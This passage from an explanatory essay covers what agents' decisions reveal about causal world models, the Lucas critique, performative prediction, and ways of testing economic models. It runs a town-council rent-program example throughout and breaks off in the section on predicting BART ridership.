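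Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved something closer to the slogan. Their theorem is about an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision after seeing some of the variables in its environment, and its payoff depends on the decision and the environment.
- The decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that the payoff depends on. A shopkeeper's order for stock, for example, doesn't alter demand.
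- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single choice is right everywhere.
- The agent does well under a large set of shifts. Each shift is an intervention that fixes or transforms variables, or a lottery between such interventions, and the agent knows which shift has happened.
- The researcher knows the payoffs and can see what the agent decides under each shift.

*Regret*, written *δ*, is how far the agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. If *δ* is zero, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole causal diagram of everything that influences the payoff, with all its probabilities. The only exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a cause that changes how much an outcome varies but not its average. If *δ* is small, the reconstruction is approximate and

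|*P*′ − *P*| ≤ *γ*(*δ*)

where *P* is any of the true probabilities, *P*′ its reconstruction, and *γ* a function that is zero at *δ* = 0 and at first grows in proportion to *δ*. The reconstruction may also miss weak causes. Richens and Everitt proved the converse as well: whoever has a good approximate causal model can use it to make decisions with low regret.

The recovery procedure consists of changing a lottery until the agent changes its mind. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 2 units from extra stock if sales are high and loses 1 if they are low. Extra stock is worth ordering when the chance of high sales is above one third. The researcher announces a lottery for the coming week. With probability *q* head office will impose a promotion, and otherwise the council will close the road outside, which guarantees low sales. The chance of high sales is then *q* times *P*(high | do(promotion)), so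 a perfect shopkeeper starts ordering extra stock at

*q* = 1 / (3 × *P*(high | do(promotion)))

The researcher raises *q* from zero, notes where the shopkeeper's decision flips and solves for the effect of a promotion, without asking for a forecast. The decision flips at 42 per cent in world A and 67 per cent in world B. If a slightly imperfect shopkeeper in world A waited until 45 per cent, the researcher would estimate the effect at 0.74 rather than 0.80.

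The example also shows why the theorem holds. The two worlds have identical records, but the best order differs between them when *q* is between 42 and 67 per cent. A shopkeeper who would decide well in either world must therefore have information that tells the two worlds apart.

This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because Richens and Everitt assume success under interventions, which already belongs to the hierarchy's interventional level. They also stress that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Surprisingly, observing one kind of decision under many shifts is enough to reveal causal relations among variables that the agent may never have seen. In 1,000 small simulated environments with two hidden variables, they recovered the causal diagrams from agents' decisions and compared the error rates of this recovery at different levels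 of regret.

They list two main limitations of the theorem. It assumes that an agent is robust to interventions on every variable, which few agents are, and that the agent's decisions don't change the environment, which many real decisions do. They expected that the second assumption could be dropped, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that change the environment.

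### Predictive models from agents that reach goals

An agent may never face a changed environment but still have to reach many different goals in the one it knows. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. From any state it can eventually reach any other, and it always has at least two available actions. The probability *p* that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.

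A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to this depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent, where *δ* is now a failure rate. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate every *p* with an error of at most

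√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For *p* = 0.8, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, this error bound is 0.06, and with goals a hundred times deeper it is 0.006. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one reveals *p* to within 0.02 if its goals are 10,001 steps deep.

The procedure works like offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on 80 per cent of pushes. The researcher gives it the goal of either raising its left arm and then getting *at most k* openings in ten pushes, or raising its right arm and then getting *more than k*. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its best plan is to choose the likelier result, and the arm it raises shows which one it chose. When *k* is 7, the chance of more than seven openings is 68 per cent, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. When *k* is 8, the chance of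 more than eight is only 38 per cent, so it switches to the left. The researcher divides 8 by the ten pushes and estimates the door's chance of opening as 0.8. More pushes give a finer estimate, but the switching point is harder to locate if the robot sometimes chooses the worse bet.

Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate results rather than goals with several steps. Such an agent can choose perfectly by knowing which of two doors is more likely to open, without knowing how likely either is.

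In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

The two theorems recover different amounts of causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more of it to cope with new environments than to reach new goals in a familiar one. For example, if promotions and high sales always occur in the same week, a shopkeeper who only chooses stock can plan for any goal by knowing how often they occur together. The shopkeeper needs to know which one causes the other when somebody else takes control of the promotions.

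### Criticisms and extensions

The theorem in the 2025 paper shows less than the word "contain" in the title suggests. It applies to any agent that behaves well enough, whatever is inside it. This includes an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal, although Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would deny that such a table has a model of anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly calls the term "world model" ambiguous, because people can regard even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing one.

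In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption of all-round competence. They prove that any imperfect agent that chooses only by its present state and goal will exceed any fixed limit on failure once goals become deep enough. This weakens the theorem of Richens and colleagues less than it might seem to, because they fix the depth in advance and their proof uses only a small set of the possible goals. But it counts against reading the theorem as a description of real agents, which are good at some things and bad at others.

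Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. Where an agent passes, their limit on the error shrinks roughly as 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. At a depth of 100, the limit is 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent from the earlier theorem. In a simulated maze of 625 cells, they put a key and a door at places where the agent had passed, and it found both by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at places where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops. To decide whether an agent passes, the tester must already know the true probability of the transition or have a good estimate of it. The method can therefore show where to trust an agent in a simulator, but someone who doesn't know how the system works can't use the method to find out.

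They also show that an agent's behaviour on goals it pursues badly reveals little about its model of the world. For any set of such goals, a researcher can invent a false world in which the same behaviour would count as good, so an observer can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model or has a right one and plans poorly.

Another extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random.

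### What success with interventions proves

People increasingly use learned models to control systems they don't understand. Richens and Everitt argue that even then "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean that the controller must have learned a causal model. They add that people can extract this model from a sufficiently capable controller.

If that is right, someone could work out a causal diagram of the town's housing market from a rent program that gave good advice under every kind of intervention. This answers part of Beisbart's worry that nobody knows whether such a program contains an explanation. But the official doesn't have the diagram until someone extracts it, and even then may not be able to take it in, since a single yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities. The theorem therefore supports claims about the program,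 or about the official and the program together, more than claims about the official alone.

The proof also depends on the model succeeding broadly, and most real successes are narrow. Suppose a promotion consists of a discount and a poster in the window, and a model correctly predicts what happens when head office imposes promotions. The model is then right about one number, *P*(high | do(promotion)). It may not show whether the discount or the poster brings in the customers, and it could badly mislead an owner who wanted to save money by keeping only the poster. To show that the model is also right about the effect of each, someone would have to change the discount and the poster separately.

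A council in the same position should ask which interventions' effects the program has already predicted correctly. If it was right about empty-flat taxes of one to three per cent that courts imposed on similar towns, that is good evidence that it can predict the effects of a two per cent tax, weaker evidence for a ten per cent tax, and almost none for a rent freeze. Even the forecast for the two per cent tax could be wrong, because landlords can change their behaviour once they know what the council is trying to do, and the earlier cases may not show this.

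## Why do economic forecasts fail when policy changes or people act on them?

An economy is harder to predict than a solar system because people respond to forecasts and policies. Landlords, for example, read forecasts and tax proposals, form expectations and change their plans, whereas publishing a forecast of a planet's orbit doesn't affect the orbit. A pattern in past data may disappear when a new policy changes what people expect, and a forecast may change its own outcome when people act on it.

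### Haavelmo's car

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo described the first difficulty in 1944, using a car as an analogy. A driver tests a car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each throttle position. The record may be very accurate, and the driver can use it to reach any chosen speed on that road. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it stops being accurate when the road gets steeper or a part wears out. Haavelmo said such a relationship has little *autonomy*, because it depends on many other things staying the same. The laws of friction and heat have far more autonomy, since they hold for a worn engine as well as a new one.

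The driver has some pragmatic understanding of the car, but only on that road. Past data alone don't show how far such understanding extends, since a relationship may have lasted for decades only because nothing disturbed it. Haavelmo thought economists needed factual knowledge and judgement to find relationships that would survive a change.

Economists now usually call a relationship *invariant* if it continues to hold under an intervention. A *structural model* has equations that describe people's choices and constraints and are meant to be invariant when policy changes. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) points out that "structural" originally meant invariant to a particular class of policies, so a relationship can be structural for a small tax but not for a rent freeze.

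### When policy advice needs structure

In 1953 Jacob Marschak asked how much an adviser needs to know about the structure of an economy. If a town has had the same tax before, in similar circumstances, the adviser can look up what happened. A structural model becomes useful when nobody has tried the policy.

Marschak's example was a new tax on a commodity. Suppose a town has never taxed hotel rooms. Guests take 500 − 2*P* rooms a night when they pay a price *P*, and hotels offer 3*P* rooms when they receive *P*. Without a tax the two are equal at a price of 100, and guests take 300 rooms. With a tax of 10 per room, guests pay 10 more than hotels receive, so

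500 − 2(*P* + 10) = 3*P*

which gives *P* = 96. Guests pay 106, hotels keep 96, and guests take 288 rooms. The adviser has predicted the effect of the tax without any data on hotel taxes. But the prediction assumes that guests respond to a tax of 10 as they would to any other price rise of 10. If nothing in past data resembles the new policy in this way, knowing the two equations doesn't help.

The adviser may also need only part of the structure. The first equation is enough to predict how many guests would stay away if the price rose to 106. Heckman calls this idea "Marschak's Maxim". Many policy questions require only some combination of a model's parameters that stays fixed under the policy, and economists can often estimate this combination more easily than the whole model. Likewise, the council can predict the effect of one tax without a complete theory of its housing market, as long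 as it has some reason to think that whatever the rent program relies on will stay the same once the tax is in force.

### The Lucas critique

Marschak's hotel guests respond to the price they see today, while Robert Lucas considered people who also look ahead. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he argued that people choose the best response to the policies they expect, so a change in policy changes their behaviour and the equations economists fitted to it. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

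His best-known target was the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Many economists inferred that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Suppose that in fact only unexpected inflation matters:

unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. For many years inflation varies around 2 per cent, and people always expect 2. The equation then becomes

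unemployment = 6 − ½ × inflation

An economist who knows nothing about expectations will find exactly this line in the data. The line forecasts unemployment perfectly, and it implies that unemployment will be 3 per cent if the government raises inflation to 6 per cent. The table shows what happens if the government tries this and later gives up.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Forecast unemployment | Actual unemployment |
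|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| At first | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Once people expect 6 per cent | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| When inflation returns to 2 per cent | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

The forecast is right at first, so an early check would wrongly reassure the government. Later, inflation is higher than at the start and unemployment is no lower, and the country must go through a period of 7 per cent unemployment to bring inflation back down to its original rate.

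The ½ in the equation may not be invariant either. In Lucas's own model, sellers see the price of what they sell but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, they have to guess whether their product has become more valuable or all prices have gone up, and they produce more only in the first case. The share of a surprise that they attribute to their own product is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

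where *τ*² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level and *σ*² how unpredictable the general level is. If the two are equal, the share is one half. If a government's attempts to surprise people make *σ*² three times as large as *τ*², the share falls to one quarter, and each surprise has half its former effect.

The effect of even an ordinary tax change can depend heavily on what firms expect. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit would increase firms' investment in equipment, assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy equipment now rather than later. Lucas calculated that a credit that is often introduced but always brief could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, the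 ratio was about 4.5, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce it.

Landlords may leave their flats empty if they expect the next council to abolish the town's tax, and rent them out if they think it is permanent. The official can enter a rate of 2 per cent into the rent program, but that number doesn't show how long landlords expect the tax to last.

Friedman wanted economists to judge theories by their predictions, and Lucas showed why it matters which predictions they check. He accepted that the large economic models of his day forecast well. Their users kept correcting them, for example by lowering an equation's constant after a run of forecasts that were too high. Such corrections account for a change in behaviour only after it has begun. That is often enough to forecast the next few months, but not to predict how people will respond to a new policy.

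### How damaging is the critique?

One response was to forecast without claiming to know the economy's structure. In 1980 Christopher Sims proposed vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all the variables. A simple version predicts next quarter's inflation, unemployment and interest rate from the last few quarters of all three. Sims objected that the restrictions in existing structural models, such as leaving a variable out of an equation, often had no good justification. His method avoids many of these restrictions, but economists still need some assumptions to separate the effects of an interest rate change from the effects of the events that led the central bank to make it.

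A vector autoregression is as exposed to the Lucas critique as any other model fitted to the past, but the critique may matter little for small policy changes. Suppose a central bank's interest rate decisions are higher than people expect as often as they are lower. One unexpectedly high rate would not change anybody's view of the bank. Twelve in a row would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening under the old policy, so people would conclude that the policy had changed. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that its own method has this weakness, and cites Eric Leeper and Tao Zha's argument that after a modest intervention "the public would take a long time to learn" that policy had changed. This is a good defence of advice about a quarter-point rise in interest rates, but not of advice about a widely publicised tax, which people would notice immediately.

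Evidence on how much behaviour shifts in practice is mixed. The relationships in large economic models broke down in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together, but supply shocks contributed to this as well as policy changes. Several Keynesian economists tested for the shifts Lucas described and concluded that other factors were the main causes of the decade's troubles. Such tests are difficult because major policy changes are rare and often coincide with many other changes. Lucas's critique therefore shows that a fitted relationship can fail under a new policy, but not how badly a particular relationship will fail.

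Structural models can also fail, because they typically derive behaviour from preferences and technology that they treat as fixed, and preferences may change. After ten years of a tax on empty flats, owners might come to think it shameful to leave a flat empty, and so keep letting their flats after the council repealed the tax.

Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon showed that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended is itself vulnerable to the Lucas critique. Roughly, people who understand how governments choose policies should already expect that a policy may change, and their past behaviour should reflect this. An economist who treats the change as a complete break therefore assumes that people with rational expectations overlooked that possibility. Grossman proposes modelling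 the government's choices as well.

Estimates of structural models can also be unreliable. Heckman calls some published estimates of how taxes and wages affect people's work "absurd". Many economists concluded from a 1986 study by Robert LaLonde that standard methods, applied to ordinary data, could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. Heckman replies that he and Joseph Hotz first checked such models against data from before the training, and that those that passed came close to the experimental results. Structural models therefore need testing as much as any others, because equations that people can read may still be wrong.

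### Forecasts that change their own target

Even if policy stays the same, people may respond to the forecast. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the answer that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. If the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps and stays within fixed limits, at least one forecast would come true if published.

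Suppose landlords use the council's forecast as a guide, so that rents rise by 2 per cent plus half the rise the council forecasts. If the council forecasts 2 per cent, rents rise by 3 per cent. If it forecasts 4 per cent, rents rise by 4 per cent and the forecast is right. The council would also approach the 4 per cent forecast by repeatedly publishing the latest actual rise as its next forecast.

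Repeatedly correcting a forecast to match the last outcome doesn't always work. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect a delay, so that the delay in minutes is 30 minus twice the forecast delay. A forecast of 10 minutes would come true. But a forecast of 11 produces a delay of 8, a forecast of 8 then produces 14, and the next two delays are 2 and 26. In examples like this, repeated correction succeeds only if changing the forecast by one minute changes the delay by less than one minute.

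In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let *D*(*θ*) be the data that arise when people use a model with parameters *θ*. A model with parameters *θ*\* is *performatively stable* if

*θ*\* = the *θ* with the smallest average error on *D*(*θ*\*)

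A stable model is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic can describe a bank that sorts applicants into a riskier and a safer group of equal size. Suppose that if the bank treated both groups alike, 70 per cent of the riskier group and 30 per cent of the safer group would default. But the bank charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes it harder for them to repay. For each percentage point by which its forecast for the riskier group exceeds 50, another 0.2 per cent of that group defaults. For each point by which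 its forecast for the safer group falls below 50, 0.2 per cent fewer of that group default, because they pay less interest.

The bank first forecasts that 70 per cent of the riskier group will default, and 74 per cent do. It retrains its model and forecasts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent default. The forecasts soon settle at 75 per cent, and exactly 75 per cent of the group then default. But one defaulter in fifteen would have repaid if the bank had treated both groups alike, and the bank has no reason to suspect this from its records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model like this one to an echo chamber, because the data it produces are never evidence against it.

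A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest error either. If the bank forecast 83 per cent, about 77 per cent of the riskier group would default. The forecast would be 6 or 7 points too high, but the average squared error for individual borrowers would be slightly lower than at 75 per cent, because outcomes would differ more between the two groups and so be easier to predict. The new forecast would do worse on the existing borrowers. All of its advantage comes from making more people default in one group and fewer in the other, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *steering*, as opposed to learning. Rewarding a bank or a council only for accurate forecasts may therefore reward it for steering people.

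*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining leads to the stable model with the largest possible error on the data that model produces. Yet many ordinary learning methods tend towards stable models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves this for any method that keeps updating its model and, in the long run, does about as well on average as the best single model chosen in hindsight. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape people's outcomes while no efficient test can tell its predictions from what actually happens.

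Accuracy is therefore even weaker evidence of understanding here than it was for planets. If the council publishes its rent forecasts and they come true, the program may have captured how the market works, or landlords may have followed the forecasts. The council could learn more by keeping some forecasts private and checking whether they are as accurate as the published ones.

### What happened to published stock predictors

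In the stock market, people can weaken a predicted pattern by trading on it. Suppose researchers discover that shares with a certain feature usually do better than others. Once they publish this, investors can buy those shares, which raises the price and leaves less profit for later buyers.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 such features from published research. They compared the returns of a portfolio based on each feature in three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the years between then and publication, and the years after publication. Returns were 26 per cent lower in the second period than in the first, and 58 per cent lower in the third. A portfolio that earned 1 per cent a month in the first period would thus have earned 0.74 per cent in the second and 0.42 per cent in the third.

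The three periods help separate luck from investors' reactions as explanations for the fall in returns. Researchers who try many features will find some that worked only by luck, and these should do worse in new data whether or not anybody has read about them. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 per cent fall as the most that such luck could explain, and attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the features from the publications. Consistent with this, they found that returns fell more for features that had looked most profitable, and were higher for portfolios of shares that are risky or hard to trade, where a discovery is harder to exploit.

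The division between luck and trading is an estimate, because something other than publication may have changed between the second and third periods. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* measures how much risk-adjusted performance falls after the original study. The year of publication alone explains 30 per cent of the differences between features in the size of this fall, and more recently published features lose more. This could mean that investors now act on research faster, or that researchers now search through more features and find more that performed well by luck.

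On average, 42 per cent of the original return remained, so the predictors were still of some use. But a correct prediction about a market, unlike one in astronomy, may hold only while few people act on it. An investor who knew *why* a feature predicted returns would have a better chance of guessing how long the pattern would last. If the pattern reflects other investors' mistakes, publication should weaken it, but if it is a reward for bearing a risk that most people dislike, it may survive.

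### Could a model learn from many policies?

The economist in the Phillips curve example went wrong partly because all the data came from one policy. Suppose instead that ten countries' central banks aim for different rates of inflation, and that people in each country expect their bank to succeed. Where the target is 2 per cent, the data follow the line *u* = 6 − ½*π*, where *u* is unemployment and *π* is inflation. Where it is 6 per cent, they follow *u* = 8 − ½*π*. A program given all ten countries' data and targets could learn that the line rises by half a point for each extra point in the target. For a new target of 4 per cent, it would correctly predict 5 per cent unemployment, even though nobody had programmed in anything about expectations.

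Lucas allowed for this. He suggested using past data to estimate how people's behaviour varies with the government's policy rule, and thought it could work if governments announced their rules and people understood them. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". In the ten countries, the program succeeds only because people believe the targets. If a bank announced 2 per cent and secretly aimed for 6, it would mislead the public and the program's predictions would be wrong.

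In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) tested learned models on many policies in economies simulated with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, a type of structural model that central banks use. Networks trained on an economy's normal history predicted it accurately under normal conditions, but their errors grew by a factor of up to 40 after very large shocks. Xu then trained the same kinds of network on equally large datasets that also covered rare events and other policy rules. This roughly halved the errors after large shocks. When a new rule took the economy into states it had not visited before, these networks' errors were 10 to 280 times smaller than those of the networks trained on the normal history.

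A learned model can therefore avoid the critique in principle, if its training covers enough policies. But a structural model had to generate the training data, because no real economy has been through all of those policies, and the households it simulates form their expectations exactly as the theory requires. If real people learn more slowly, or don't believe the government, a network trained on these data will reproduce the theory's mistakes, and their source will be harder to see.

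Xu also explains why more data from a single policy wouldn't be enough. A model that has learned how this year's taxes and investment determine next year's stock of machines can be used with a new tax rule, because the same arithmetic applies. But prices and spending depend on what people expect the new rule to do in every later year, and Xu argues that the only way to predict them is to solve the structural model again under that rule. That seems right for a network trained on one rule, but it is too strong as a general claim, because the networks trained on several rules did much better without solving the model.

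Real data are much scarcer. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) point out that economic mechanisms change over time, that policies can take months or years to have an effect, and that datasets rarely record how households, firms and markets respond to the same event. They think learning an economy's behaviour from data alone is still too difficult. Their model uses economic theory to determine how the economy changes from year to year, and trains simulated households to imitate real ones. But simulated households that copy how people behaved under past policies may still not respond to a new policy as real people would.

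Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, argues that a model that predicts imperfectly across many settings can be more valuable than one that is very accurate in a single setting, because people can apply what they learn in one setting to decisions in another. The council might therefore prefer a program that makes moderate errors in fifty towns with different housing policies to one that fits the council's own past data almost perfectly.

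Even data from fifty towns would not show what happens when a council uses the program to set its taxes, as this one is about to do, because none of those towns did so. Once landlords know the council uses the program, they can buy a copy, work out which rents and vacancies would lead it to recommend a lower tax, and adjust what they report.

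## How is a model's understanding of an economy tested?

Before the council acts on the rent program, it needs evidence that the program is accurate beyond the records it was built from. Social scientists test models for this in several ways. The weakest test is whether a model can predict data that its makers set aside, and the strongest is whether it can predict a policy's effects before anyone has seen them.

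### Forecasts on held-out data

A model with enough parameters can reproduce its training data perfectly and still be useless on other data, so researchers hold back some of the data and test the model on that. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised such a test, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The 160 teams that took part had records of 4,242 American families from a child's birth to age 9, with 12,942 variables on each family. For half of the families, the teams also saw six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

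The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. A simple formula using four variables that an expert picked did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

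Researchers had already published more than 750 articles based on these data and believed they had learned a lot from them. Salganik and colleagues call this an "understanding/prediction paradox" and consider three ways to resolve it. Perhaps researchers understand children's lives poorly. Perhaps prediction is a bad measure of understanding, which can also come from careful description or from knowing causes. Or perhaps what researchers understand is correct but incomplete, because they can't yet explain why such outcomes are so hard to predict. Knowing causes doesn't guarantee good predictions about individuals. A doctor may know how smoking causes lung cancer and still be unable to say which of two smokers will get it. A poor score on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that somebody lacks an explanation. A good score is also weak evidence of an explanation, since a barometer can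 help predict the weather without containing one.

Forecasts of a whole economy are harder to judge, because each country has only one history. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated Austria's economy with an *agent-based model*, which represents individual households, firms and banks and lets them trade. The firms belong to 64 industries, and the agents follow rules of thumb instead of calculating the best possible plan. Poledna and colleagues started the model from the state of the economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it forward for up to three years and averaged 500 runs.

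The simulation's three-year GDP forecasts had a typical error of about 3 per cent, roughly half the 5.8 per cent of a vector autoregression. The difference isn't statistically significant. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still turn up about half the time. Three-year forecasts that start a quarter apart cover mostly the same events, so the 39 starting points provide much less evidence than 39 independent forecasts would. The result also depends on which method the simulation is compared with. A formula that predicts GDP growth only from its last value had an error of 2.9 per cent, slightly lower than the simulation's.

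That formula can't predict what closing restaurants would do, whereas Poledna and colleagues could use their simulation to forecast the effects of Austria's pandemic lockdowns. But the GDP test gives little reason to trust the simulation's detail, since the formula predicted GDP just as well without it.

Testing a model on more countries partly makes up for the shortage of historical data. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) built a successor in which households also buy, sell and rent out homes, and tuned its free parameters to data. They tested it on 38 countries. In 33 of them, it forecast every quantity tested, including GDP, inflation and investment, with lower errors than both the earlier simulation and the simple formula.

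A model's measured accuracy also depends on which years are tested. *The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) describes a simulation with no fitted parameters, which needs only a table of what each industry buys from the others. It reports that the simulation's forecasts of Austrian GDP growth were off by an average of 0.42 percentage points in ordinary years, compared with 0.48 for the best professional forecaster. Over all nine years, including crises, the average errors were 1.22 and 0.91 points. Mi and colleagues forecast output, consumption and productive capital in 2024 to within 0.8 per cent, but found abrupt turning points, such as the one in 2020, harder to predict. In a calm year, most of the economy continues as before, so a model can forecast well without capturing what would change it.

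### How much is there to predict?

A score of 0.2 might be close to the best that anyone could achieve, or it might be terrible. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that being right 55 per cent of the time would be a striking success for someone predicting whether a share will rise from its past returns, but a dismal failure for someone predicting the movement of the Earth. They therefore measure a theory's *completeness*, the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

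completeness = (*E*(naive) − *E*(theory)) / (*E*(naive) − *E*(best))

where *E*(naive) is the average error of a naive guess, *E*(theory) the error of the theory, and *E*(best) the error of the best attainable prediction from the same information. If these errors are 10, 7 and 5, the theory has removed 3 of the 5 units of error that anyone could remove, so it is 60 per cent complete. The other 5 units are out of reach unless somebody collects new kinds of information.

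Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best attainable error with a lookup table that predicts, for each situation, the average response people gave to it in the training data. In one application, 179 students each stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The researchers compare two theories of such choices. In *expected utility* theory, people weigh how much each prize is worth to them by its probability. *Cumulative prospect theory* also allows people to distort probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains.

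| Prediction rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average prize (naive guess) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Nobody could reduce the error of 67 much without knowing more about the lotteries or the students, even though it looks large. By contrast, when people tried to invent random series of coin flips, the best theory of their mistakes was only 24 per cent complete, so a better theory could explain much more.

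The method needs many observations of each situation, so it wouldn't work for the Fragile Families data, where hardly any two families match on thousands of variables. Nobody can therefore use such a table to tell whether the winning teams were near the limit. Completeness also depends on which situations the researchers choose. A theory of how people play was 68 per cent complete for one set of simple games and 97 per cent for another.

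The table itself scores 100 per cent by definition, but it is not a theory of risk, just as a stored list of moves is not a theory of tic-tac-toe. A theory can also have high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with *restrictiveness*, which measures how badly a theory fits artificial data about conceivable human behaviour. A theory with low restrictiveness rules out little. According to Liang, machine learning usually achieves high completeness through this kind of flexibility.

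In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) separates what a theory predicts from what researchers fit to the data. Einsiedler draws the parameters from values considered plausible in earlier studies instead of choosing the ones that best fit the test data. Prospect theory then keeps 66 per cent of its fitted completeness and expected utility keeps 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory in which people especially dislike results below their expectations, keeps only 3 per cent, so almost all of its apparent success came from fitting. The council could apply a similar test by requiring the supplier to fix every number in the program before seeing the town's records.

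### Transfer to new settings

Held-out data normally come from the same place as the training data, so a program could predict the town's held-out rents well and still fail in the next town. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this with lotteries, using 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers. It compared the two economic theories with two black-box learners: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many automatically built decision trees, and a flexible form of regression.

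When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same group, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's. They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided each method's error on the new group by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when trained on that group, so a score of 1 means the transferred method did as well as the best method trained there.

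| | Prospect theory | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| A very good transfer (5th percentile) | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| A very bad transfer (95th percentile) | 2.62 | 6.42 |

When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had seen the same lotteries, the difference almost vanished. The black boxes had predicted less accurately because the lotteries were new, not because they had memorised quirks of the people they were trained on. This could happen to a random forest because it predicts by averaging answers from its training data. If nobody in those data valued a lottery at more than $100, it can't predict that anyone would value one at $500. Prospect theory can, because it has a formula for prizes of any size.

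Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap, so the black boxes' weakness is partly due to the lack of variety in their training data. For the council, this suggests that the program may do worse with an unfamiliar tax rate than with an unfamiliar town. That is a problem for the official, because testing a new policy means asking the program a new question.

### Predicting what a policy will do

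In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building the BART railway, and the economist Daniel McFadden set out to predict how many commuters would use it. His team surveyed travellers in 1972, before it opened, and interviewed people again in 1975, when it was running. His model assumed that commuters choose the way of travelling that suits them best, given its cost, the time it takes and similar features. If *V* is the value of an option on these grounds, the share of commuters who choose option *i* is

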